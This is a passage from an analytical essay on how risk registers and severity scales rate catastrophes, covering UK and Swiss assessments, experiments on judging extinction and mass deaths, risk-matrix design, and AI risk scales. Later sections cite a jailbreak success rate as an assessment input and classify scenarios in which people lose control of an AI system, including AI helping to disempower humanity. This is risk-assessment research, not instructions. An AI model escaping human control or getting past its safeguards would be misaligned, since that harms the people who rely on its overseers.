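The UK government then carried out what it called the most substantial review of the assessment since the assessment began, and said the Lords inquiry had informed the review. The *National Risk Register* (2023) sets out the results. Assessors now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. They also score a disaster's effect on the government's own ability to deliver services, a lesson from COVID-19. The register contains far more of the classified material than before.

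A longer assessment period slightly raises the likelihood rating of rare events. A hazard with a 0.05% chance each year has a 0.1% chance over two years and 0.25% over five, which moves it from the lowest likelihood level to the next. Attacks are still assessed over two years but appear on the same matrix. An accident is therefore plotted as 2.5 times as likely as an attack with the same annual probability. This matters for pandemics, which could begin either way.

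The Lords committee had complained that the assessment failed to account for chronic risks. The government responded by moving them to a separate process, the reverse of what the committee seemed to want. That may produce better analysis of each risk, but nobody can now compare AI or climate change with a pandemic on a common scale. The review also set no upper limit for the top level, and the 2023 and 2025 editions both put every death toll above 1,000 in it.

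### Damage in francs

Switzerland's 2025 national risk analysis plots the damage from each hazard in francs. This scale has no top category, so two disasters that would both be rated "catastrophic" in Britain can appear at different heights. If a pandemic did 500 billion francs of damage and a water failure did 20 billion, a reader could see that the pandemic did 25 times as much damage.

Deaths and lost services need a price before they can go on an open-ended axis in francs, and setting that price is a political choice. The British method sets no explicit price, but its thresholds imply one. Even an open-ended axis can distinguish only between disasters that analysts include and can measure. Boyd and Wilson used an earlier version of the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war between other countries would affect a country that stayed out of it, and found the upper impact categories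 "seriously inadequate".

### From a rating to a budget

Britain gives its top-rated risks special treatment. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government says the Cabinet Office co-chairs boards for a number of catastrophic risks and has written a central operational plan for each one. In the foreword to a progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), ministers write that they take biological risks "incredibly seriously" because these risks regularly top the register.

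Giving pandemics and water failures the same rating matters less if every catastrophic risk gets a plan. But plans are cheap compared with vaccines, spare hospital beds and new water mains, and there is little evidence that ratings guide decisions about these larger expenses.

The UK's preparation for a pandemic before COVID-19 suggests that a high rating can have little effect. Pandemics had been in the highest tier of national security risks for a decade, and the risk matrix also placed them near the top. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the official report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. A participant told the Lords committee that ministers and officials, busy with the Brexit referendum and its aftermath, lacked the will to act on the lessons. The Biological Security Strategy followed in 2018, with one of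 its 48 pages on implementation, and the government had carried out very little of it by the time COVID-19 arrived.

The problem remained in November 2026, when *Are we ready?*, a House of Lords report by another committee, called the UK "underprepared". It said most resilience plans were out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time rather than several at once.

Registers are good evidence of how governments rate risks, but weak evidence of what they do about them. Neither Boyd and Wilson's comparison nor Kohler's findings on COVID-19 shows whether a risk's rating affects its budget. The water entry's rating has risen by four levels while the pandemic's has stayed the same, so a researcher could check over the next few years whether spending on water supplies also rises, and whether any of that money comes out of pandemic preparations.

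## What experiments show about how people judge very large harms

People tend to treat very large harms as nearly alike. They distinguish between them better when a question or chart spells out the difference, but their priorities seem harder to change than their judgments. The evidence comes from experiments on human extinction, rescue programmes and risk matrices, in which researchers gave different people different versions of the same task. National risk registers can't provide this comparison because every official works from the same version.

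### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people would not consider extinction far worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

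Of 257 British participants who saw this plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw one of four variants. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In the third, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction. In the fourth, they were told that survivors would recover and enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

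| Version | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages exclude anyone who didn't give the expected ranking, including a third of the students who saw the plain version. In the three general samples, every increase is statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States.

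Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra results fit this, since people presumably feel less for zebras. But participants in the plain version weren't told whether humanity could recover. Someone who doubted that the surviving fifth could rebuild might care a great deal about future generations and still judge the loss of the first 80% to be greater. Participants in the long-term version were told that recovery was possible, so part of the rise from 23% to 50% may come from this new information.

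The answers also put limits on how much worse people consider extinction. If $D_1$ is the harm of the 80% catastrophe and $D_2$ the further harm of extinction, then extinction is

$$\frac{D_1 + D_2}{D_1} = 1 + \frac{D_2}{D_1}$$

times as bad. This is less than 2 for anyone who thinks $D_1$ is greater, and counting deaths alone makes it 1.25. Most people who saw the plain version would therefore have no use for a scale that set the two events a factor of ten apart. The minority think extinction is more than twice as bad, which could mean three times or a million times.

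But both catastrophes kill billions of people. A person who considers them almost equally bad may still think either one is vastly worse than an accident with 1,000 deaths, and the experiment didn't include that comparison.

### Changing the numbers without changing the priorities

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in a US sample and 40% in a Chinese one. The same people thought the actual chance was 5% and 15%, respectively.

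The researchers then tried to make the size of extinction more vivid. Half of 1,000 Americans first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Even the lower figure is far out of proportion to the death toll, since extinction would kill about 8,300 times as many people as the loss of the city. Judged by expected deaths, anyone who would give top priority to the certain destruction of the city should do the same for a 0.012% chance of extinction. The median answer of 9.5% was almost 800 times higher.

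Participants also rated their preference between reducing extinction risk and spending on healthcare, education, law and order, transport or homelessness, on a scale from −3 to +3. The question about the city made no significant difference to these ratings, which averaged 0.64 with it and 0.54 without it.

In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Most passed the practice questions, and the researchers told them to use the method in their answers. Their priorities were almost the same as those of the untrained group (−0.69 compared with −0.68), but the training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

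This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that clearer information about severity will redirect money. But the experiments compared extinction with everyday public services, and someone can reasonably put healthcare first for reasons unrelated to death tolls. A risk manager who uses a matrix has to compare one disaster with another instead. Coleman and colleagues say future research should compare extinction with lesser catastrophes.

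### Insensitivity to the number of victims

Researchers have done more work on smaller disasters. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people place less value on saving a fixed number of lives when more lives are at risk. They call this "psychophysical numbing" because the senses work in a similar way, so that one more candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one.

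In their simplest experiment, 54 students compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students never compared these two with each other, but they favoured the small-camp programme more strongly when each was paired with a transport or employment project. When asked directly afterwards, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all knew that the number saved was the same.

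Another 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated its benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones, and chose to send it 93% of the time for small camps and 59% for large ones. These figures exclude students who wrongly believed the plane would save more people in a small camp.

In a third experiment, students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds asked for more when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw three treatments together, with the reduction in deaths for each, most gave the top rank to the treatment that saved the most lives. Only 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

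The results have replicated only in part. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that camp size explains after other factors are set aside. The water-plane result held up twice, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 in the original. The paired-programme result reversed in all three attempts, with people favouring the larger camp (0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 in the other direction in the original). Whether numbing appears at all may therefore depend on how a question sets up the comparison.

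None of these experiments used a death toll or a population at risk above 290,000. They also varied the share of people saved, whereas a severity scale rates the total killed. An earlier study of war deaths, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues summarise, is closer to the point. It fitted people's impressions of wars to the formula

$$\text{perceived size} = k N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of deaths and $k$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 1, a war with twice the deaths seems twice as large. The estimate was 0.32, so a war with nine times the deaths seems only about twice as large. If the formula held far beyond the range of any war, extinction would seem about 160 times as bad as an accident with 1,000 deaths, although it would kill 8.3 million times as many people. This is severe compression, but it still preserves more information than a scale that gives both events a 5.

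When the researchers presented the same war casualties as deaths per day, $\beta$ rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional.

Some models predict that people lose all sensitivity to the size of a harm. In an article for the British Academy, Olivola proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with the tolls they are used to hearing about. In a country with few mass deaths, such as Britain, a medium-sized disaster would then seem shocking, while very large ones would seem much alike. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which compassion fell as soon as a second child was in danger.

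Dickert and colleagues also describe two ways people could reasonably value lives. One is to count every life equally, and the other is to do so only up to a threshold $T$, beyond which the group's survival is in danger and each further life counts for more. They write the second as $R = XN^b$, where $R$ is the response to $N$ victims, $X$ is the response to one victim, and $b$ is 1 below the threshold and greater than 1 above it. If $b$ were 1.1, the death of all 8.3 billion people would count about ten times as much as the number of deaths alone implies. This is a reason to add a severity level, but nobody has measured $b$ for extinction, so how far up that level belongs is unknown.

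### Deaths in the millions

At least one experiment used a death toll in the millions. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city could replace an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers (Stanford News, 2017). The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and two million, a hundred times the possible American deaths, in another. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59% would support a president who ordered the strike in either version, so multiplying the deaths by 20 made almost no difference to approval. However, fewer than half preferred the deadlier strike to continuing the invasion.

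This result is weak evidence of extreme numbing because approval is a poor measure of severity. Respondents could think two million deaths far worse than 100,000 and still back a president in wartime. Critics have also challenged the conclusion that Americans care little about protecting civilians. UMass Amherst describes a later survey by Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery in which over 80% of respondents said that civilians should never be the object of attack. That question is about whether to attack civilians at all, so the answers don't show that people distinguish between the two death tolls.

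### How people read a risk matrix

A severity scale gives people categories, so they don't have to rely on feelings about large numbers, but they can still misread the categories. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, using matrices with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The researchers found almost no earlier experimental work on how people understand these charts.

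In the first experiment, participants saw imaginary flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. They were good at reading off a risk's position, averaging about 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8, but averaged only 7.2 to 7.8 out of 18 on questions that required comparing risks across uneven steps, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more. The logarithmic matrix beat the text by about half a point, but neither experiment found a significant difference between it and the standard matrix.

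In the second experiment, some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times as large as the one before. The average comparison score was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Scores were still higher with the 1-to-625 labels after the researchers removed questions that participants could answer by reading those labels directly. Printing the explanations on the axes instead of in a separate key made no overall difference.

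Suppose one project lowers a flood's impact from level 5 to level 4, and another lowers an equally likely flood's impact from level 3 to level 1. With ordinary labels, the second project seems to achieve twice as much. With multiplying labels, the reductions are 500 and 24, so the first achieves about 20 times as much. Participants could have worked this out with either set of labels, but many apparently needed to see it on the chart.

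Experts have trouble with such scales too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so with logarithmic axes. Colour can cause a separate problem. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the matrix experiments, reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. The bias would count against the food stocks and shelters in the earlier example, because they leave the extinction risk in the same cell.

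Better labels can't fix the problem of a top level with no upper limit. The top impact level in these experiments was described only as "catastrophic". Labelling it 625 implies that everything in it is about five times as bad as the level below, which is badly wrong if it includes both 2,000 deaths and human extinction. To use multiplying labels without misleading people, designers would have to divide the top level or give it an upper limit.

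### Would extra levels add information or noise?

A sceptic could argue that people judge very large harms as similar whatever scale they use. If assessors can't tell a million deaths from a billion, they will use the extra levels inconsistently, making the ranking noisier as well as more detailed. Responses to the plain extinction question and the flat approval for nuclear strikes support this view, as does the 2025 Delphi survey, in which experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level. Coleman and colleagues' results suggest a further problem, that people may understand a difference in scale and still spend money as before.

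The opposite argument is that a scale should state the difference because people don't feel it. The most direct evidence for this is the effect of the multiplying labels, because it comes from a change to a matrix. The disease experiment also supports it, since most students favoured saving more lives once they saw the options together. Presenting war casualties per day had a similar effect, and a few sentences about the long term doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

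The argument for stating the difference is stronger than the sceptic's when it comes to rating harms. An assessor who estimates five million deaths doesn't need to feel how large that number is to put it in a level marked "one million to ten million". Assessors will disagree mainly because the estimate is uncertain, and a scale with one open-ended band hides that uncertainty without reducing it. The sceptic's argument is stronger on priorities, because no experiment has shown that a clearer severity scale changes how people divide a budget among catastrophes.

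### The missing experiment

No known experiment has randomly assigned risk managers to severity scales with and without levels above mass casualties, then compared their priorities. Members of the public are not a perfect substitute for risk managers. In the first matrix experiment, the format had no detectable effect on people who already knew risk matrices, although the sample may have included too few of them to detect an effect.

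A useful test would have two stages, because in many organisations the people who rate risks are not the people who pay to reduce them. In the first stage, risk managers would rate the same written hazards on one of three scales:

- five levels, with everything above 1,000 deaths in the top one
- seven levels, with the top one divided at a million and at a billion deaths
- seven levels, with the two extra ones dividing small harms instead

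The third scale is a control, because people may spread their attention across whatever categories they see. If both seven-level scales changed the results equally, the cause would be the number of levels, not the information about large harms.

In the second stage, executives who had not read the hazard descriptions would divide a budget using only the finished matrices. A fourth group would see the five-level matrix with an estimated death toll printed beside each risk. This would show whether an organisation needs new severity levels or could just add the estimated death toll to its existing matrix.

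The hazards should include pairs that a five-level matrix puts in the wrong order, such as the cyberattack and the pandemic in the earlier four-hazard example. They should also include a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, which amounts to only about eight expected deaths. If executives with the longer scale spent heavily on that hazard, the extra levels would have made them overreact to severity. The researchers would have to tell the executives that a given sum reduces every hazard's probability by the same proportion, so that expected deaths determine the best use of the money.

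If extra severity levels mostly add noise, risk managers should disagree more about how to classify hazards, even after adjusting for the number of levels, and executives' budgets should improve little or not at all. If the levels supply missing information, more money should go to the hazards with the most expected deaths, and the one-in-a-billion hazard should still receive little.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Let $d$ be the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

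$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. The multiplying labels had an effect of about 0.7 on comparison scores, which would require only 33 people per group. Given how little Coleman and colleagues managed to shift priorities, the effect on budgets is likely to be smaller. At 0.3, each group would need about 180 people, or roughly 720 executives for the four kinds of matrix, plus the risk managers for the first stage. Recruiting them would be expensive, and they would still be spending imaginary money. A company or government with many departments could run a cheaper and more realistic version by giving the new scale to half of them at random and comparing their next budgets.

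## Scales designed to separate the worst outcomes

A scale can separate human extinction from smaller disasters if it has more levels at the top, or if it records whether the harm is permanent as well as how large it is. An organisation can also take irreversible outcomes off the scale and handle them under a separate rule. Each approach fixes part of the problem, but only a scale for asteroids has been in use for a long time.

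### Six levels of harm

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Engineers break a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the method to general-purpose AI and rate the severity of each scenario on six levels:

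| Level | Deaths, from | Width of level | Damage, from | Out of work for a year, from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal | 1 | 20 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | 35 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | 57 | $7 billion | 200,000 | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | 88 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | 143 | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
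| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 17 | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living | A third world war |

The thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If $F_k$ is the $k$th number in the sequence, level $n$ ends at

$$U(n) = \text{Round}\left(\prod_{k=8}^{n+7} F_k\right).$$

The eighth Fibonacci number is 21, so level 1 ends at about 20 deaths. The ninth is 34, so level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700. Multiplying by 55, 89 and 144 in turn gives the upper limits of levels 3, 4 and 5. By the same formula, level 6 would end at 117 billion deaths, but in practice it ends at 8.3 billion, the number of people alive.

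Levels 1 to 5 get steadily wider, which Wisakanto and colleagues justify on the grounds that AI harms can cascade from one scale to the next. But they chose the starting point in the sequence to produce practical thresholds, so the formula is a convenient way to space the levels and doesn't show how AI disasters grow.

Two figures in the table look like misprints. The damage thresholds for levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equal $10 million per death. At that rate, level 4 should begin at $400 billion, ten times the printed figure, and one of the paper's examples of a level 4 disaster involves losses of $500 billion. The unemployment thresholds stay close to 300 people per death until level 5, where the figure drops from 12 million to 15,000 instead of rising to about a billion. The damage threshold for level 6 is also below the $5 quadrillion the pattern implies, but this may be deliberate, since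 a loss that large would exceed the value of everything people own.

The six levels separate many outcomes that other scales combine. California's threshold of 50 deaths falls in level 2, OpenAI's "thousands" in level 3 and the seven million reported deaths from COVID-19 in level 5. The five-level scale in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, which the 2025 Delphi survey used, puts a loss of $100 billion in the same level as an existential threat. The six-level scale puts that loss in level 3, once the apparent misprint is corrected.

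The top level is now the narrowest of the six, spanning a factor of 17. If we again assume that the probabilities of hazards range over four orders of magnitude, independently of their death tolls, ranking the hazards in level 6 by probability alone would put about 9% of pairs in the wrong order. The figure is a third for a band that begins at 1,000 deaths. It is about 16% for level 5, so most of the remaining compression is below the top level.

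The extra levels don't separate permanent outcomes from temporary ones. Level 6 includes extinction and an AI system that helps to "robustly disempower humanity", perhaps permanently. It also includes a nuclear war between major powers, from which humanity might recover. An AI system that enables extreme social control and oppression is an example of level 5, whether the oppression lasts ten years or forever.

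### The worked hazards on the longer scale

Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity with nine likelihood levels, eight of which are a factor of ten wide. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
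| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier four-hazard example, a five-by-five matrix ranked a cyberattack (hazard A) above a pandemic (B) and put human extinction (C) last. The new table reverses or nearly reverses that order, depending on the period the assessors choose. The example gave probabilities for a decade, while Wisakanto and colleagues mention one year and five years as options. The table below converts the probabilities to those periods, assuming each risk is constant over time.

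| Hazard | Deaths | Five-by-five score | Risk level, ten years | Five years | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Human extinction | 8.3 billion | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B. Pandemic | 5 million | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| A. Cyberattack | 2,000 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Extinction ranks first in every case. Over five years, all three hazards rank in the same order as their expected deaths. Over one year or ten years, the cyberattack ties with the pandemic, although the pandemic has 125 times as many expected deaths. They tie over ten years because the cyberattack's probability is exactly 10%, the lower limit of the highest likelihood level. At 9.9%, the cyberattack's risk level would be 6.

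The table can still rank a small risk above a far larger one. A 10% chance of 700 deaths gets a risk level of 7, while a 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths gets 6, despite having over 5,000 times as many expected deaths. This error is still large, though smaller than in the five-by-five matrix, where the chemical leak outranked extinction despite a 92,000-fold difference.

The three cells at the highest risk level, 9, cover everything from a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths to the certain extinction of humanity, a 24,000-fold range in expected deaths. An assessment's summary page reports the highest level that any scenario reached, so once one scenario is at 9, the headline figure can't go any higher. Wisakanto and colleagues reduce this problem by also producing a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, which lets readers tell the three cells apart.

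### Estimates without a record

Likelihood levels that go down to one in 100 million can be criticized as falsely precise. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that people have trouble telling very small probabilities apart and that nobody can properly check estimates for events that have never happened. They reply that choosing a band requires less precision than choosing a single number. The risk table also limits the effect of errors in the weakest estimates. For extinction, the risk level falls only from 8 to 6 as the probability drops from just under 1% to one in 100 million.

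The method of breaking a scenario into steps produces estimates that are part measurement and part guess. In one of the paper's formulas,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

Suppose assessors give a model a 50% chance of being able to help create a pathogen that could kill a billion people. Testers get past its safeguards in 30% of their attempts, so the assessors use that figure for the second step. They guess that such misuse would lead to a pandemic of that size one time in 10,000. The product is 0.0015%, or one in 67,000, which gives a risk level of 7.

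The measured figure adds little uncertainty, because the true value for that step can be at most about three times higher. The guess at the last step could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If it is ten times too low, the risk level rises to 8, and if it is 1,000 times too high, the level falls to 6. An assessor can therefore defend a rating of "6 to 8" but not the probability of one in 67,000.

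Data is scarcest at the top of the severity scale. Several wars and pandemics have killed more than 3.5 million people, so level 5 has a historical record, even though AI caused none of these events. No known event has killed 500 million. Ending the scale at level 5 would give a disaster of that size the same rating as COVID-19 without supplying the missing data.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it is plausible matter more than a precise probability. This approach needs a lower limit on probability, or any imaginable route to extinction would qualify, but their likelihood scale has a gap between its two lowest levels. The second-lowest level stops at one in 100 million and the lowest begins at one in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction belongs to neither. An assessor would give it a risk level of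 6 by rounding up or 0 by rounding down.

### Present harms

A longer scale can also lower the ranking of present harms. A level 1 harm never gets a risk level above 4, even if it is certain, and a level 2 harm never gets above 5. Extinction gets at least 6 at any probability above one in 100 million. A hospital's diagnostic software that was certain to cause 50 deaths next year would have a risk level of 5, below the 6 for a one-in-50-million chance of extinction.

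That order is correct by expected deaths, which are 50 and 166. But the 50 could come from hospital records, while the 166 is a guess. The order is also a poor guide to where to spend money. If correcting the software costs $1 million, each life saved costs $20,000. A $1 billion programme that halved the extinction risk would save 83 lives in expectation, at about $12 million each.

Raman and colleagues warn that focusing on the misuse of advanced AI, sometimes in futuristic scenarios, can draw attention away from current hazards. The first draft of their report, in November 2024, dealt mainly with malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After discussions with outside experts, they added slower harms to the final version, such as large-scale discrimination and economic losses from automation.

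An organisation can give work on present harms a separate budget, so that repairing the software doesn't compete with preventing extinction for money. It would still have to decide the size of each budget, and no severity scale can settle that. Comparing the cost per life saved would at least draw attention to cheap repairs.

### Colours for asteroids and other global risks

Astronomers also have to rate very large harms with small probabilities. Their Torino scale, in use since 1999, rates each asteroid from 0 to 10 by the chance that it will hit the Earth and the energy of the impact. At levels 8 to 10 a collision is certain, and the levels differ in the damage it would cause: local destruction at 8, regional devastation at 9, and a global climatic catastrophe at 10.

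The top three levels distinguish the destruction of a city from the destruction of civilisation. However, level 10 has no upper limit, so it covers both an asteroid that would wreck harvests for a few years and one that would kill everyone. The scale also ranks certainty above size. An impact that is certain but local rates 8, while a serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe rates 6 or 7. That order makes sense for a public warning, since people near the impact need to leave, but it would be a poor guide to how much to spend on each threat.

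Astronomers can correct their ratings quickly because they can measure an asteroid's orbit, but researchers who rate AI risks have no comparable measurement. In early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, with a chance of impact that peaked at about 3%. Further observations brought the rating down to 0 within weeks.

Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their colour scale for global catastrophic and existential risks on the Torino scale. Their six colours run from white to purple, and each stands for a range of probabilities over the next 100 years. They rate asteroids green; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; synthetic biology, nanotechnology and full-scale nuclear war orange; and AI red.

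These colours mainly separate the risks by probability. Severity can adjust a rating, but the scale has no fixed severity levels. A regional nuclear war that causes a global food shortage and synthetic biology are both rated orange, although one might kill far fewer people than the other. The scale therefore helps rank hazards within the top band of an ordinary matrix, but it doesn't divide that band by the size of the harm.

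When nobody knows a risk's probability, as with AI, the colour represents how much prevention the risk requires. Turchin and Denkenberger defend this by arguing that the right precautions often don't depend much on the exact probability. But experts choose the colour by first deciding how much prevention to recommend, so an official can't learn from it how much prevention to fund.

A reader of their summary also objected that one colour can't describe global warming, because some warming in the next century seems likely while an extreme version is much less so. Turchin and Denkenberger replied that there are two types of global warming. They would also reserve the term "global catastrophe" for something like a single event, because otherwise a steady cause of death such as cancer would count as one. This keeps the list short but leaves out harm that builds up gradually.

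### Severity and persistence

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds persistence as a second axis alongside severity. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The playbook uses them to distinguish three kinds of event in which people lose control of an AI system. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually stop it. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

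Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They converted each cost $D$, in dollars, into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, where Stix and colleagues place extinction, scores 100. A deviation costs at most about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues set this limit by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least that much.

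Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the chart, so every scenario has equal scores for severity and persistence, and all 12 lie on a diagonal line. The second axis therefore adds no information. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ but consider them nearly equivalent for these scenarios, since longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more.

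Pricing extinction at $550 trillion also values each life at only about $66,000. At the $10 million per death that the six-level scale implies, a pandemic that killed 55 million people would cost $550 trillion and score 100, the same as extinction. At the same rate, extinction would cost $83 quadrillion and score about 115. A logarithmic scale in dollars can separate the worst outcomes only if the assigned cost keeps rising with the number of deaths.

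Even with separate estimates, persistence would differ from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping falling dominoes, not to standing them up again. If a cyberattack erases every copy of a country's land records and engineers stop it within an hour, its persistence is low but the loss is permanent. A mild computer worm that takes ten years to remove has high persistence, although its victims can recover completely.

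The note on recovery described earlier would better separate the worst outcomes. The table below adds that note to the six-level scale for four cases from the discussion of extinction.

| Outcome | Deaths | Six-level severity, by deaths | Could humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 10 million | 5 | Yes, within years |
| War that kills 99% of people | 8.2 billion | 6 | Probably, over a long period |
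| Human extinction | 8.3 billion | 6 | No |
| Bloodless permanent dictatorship | Few or none | Not rated | No, if it really is permanent |

The playbook's chart has no place for the dictatorship either, because Stix and colleagues considered human disempowerment too uncertain to include. For a war or a dictatorship, an assessor might have to write "probably" in the recovery column or give a range.

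### A separate rule for irreversible outcomes

Once assessors mark an outcome as irreversible for humanity, an organisation could apply a fixed probability limit to it instead of ranking it against other hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues cite such a limit in aviation, where the probability of a catastrophic failure must be below $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, per flight hour.

In industries like aviation, engineers can often support such a figure because they know how often individual parts fail and can combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that modern AI models don't divide into parts like this, and that a model may fail in ways its designers never anticipated. A company could therefore adopt aviation's number without being able to show that it had met it.

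Choosing the limit is also difficult. If society would accept $c$ expected deaths a year from a hazard that could kill $N$ people, the highest acceptable annual probability is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{c}{N}.$$

If $c$ is 1, the limit for extinction is one in 8.3 billion a year. A looser limit, such as one in a million, would allow 8,300 expected deaths a year. Forecasters would disagree about whether AI met even the looser limit. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2030 was 25 times this limit, and the superforecasters' was an eighth of it. Those forecasts covered all AI, so a regulator would also have to divide the limit among developers. If twenty companies each used a full allowance of one in a million, they would together create a risk of one in 50,000.

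Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. If a company's estimates could be ten times too low, it should act when they reach a tenth of the limit. Their advice to match likelihoods to severity could also lead to severity bands based on the number of deaths, each with its own limit. The figures below illustrate the idea, but their report does not propose them.

| Deaths | Highest acceptable probability per year | Expected deaths allowed per year |
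|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 to 10 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 to 10 |
| Over 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 to 0.08 |

Graded limits treat large and small catastrophes consistently. A company could gather evidence about the first band, but no assessor could demonstrate a probability as low as one in 100 billion. A limit that low would either stop every project that could conceivably kill a billion people or encourage companies to make up a probability that meets it.

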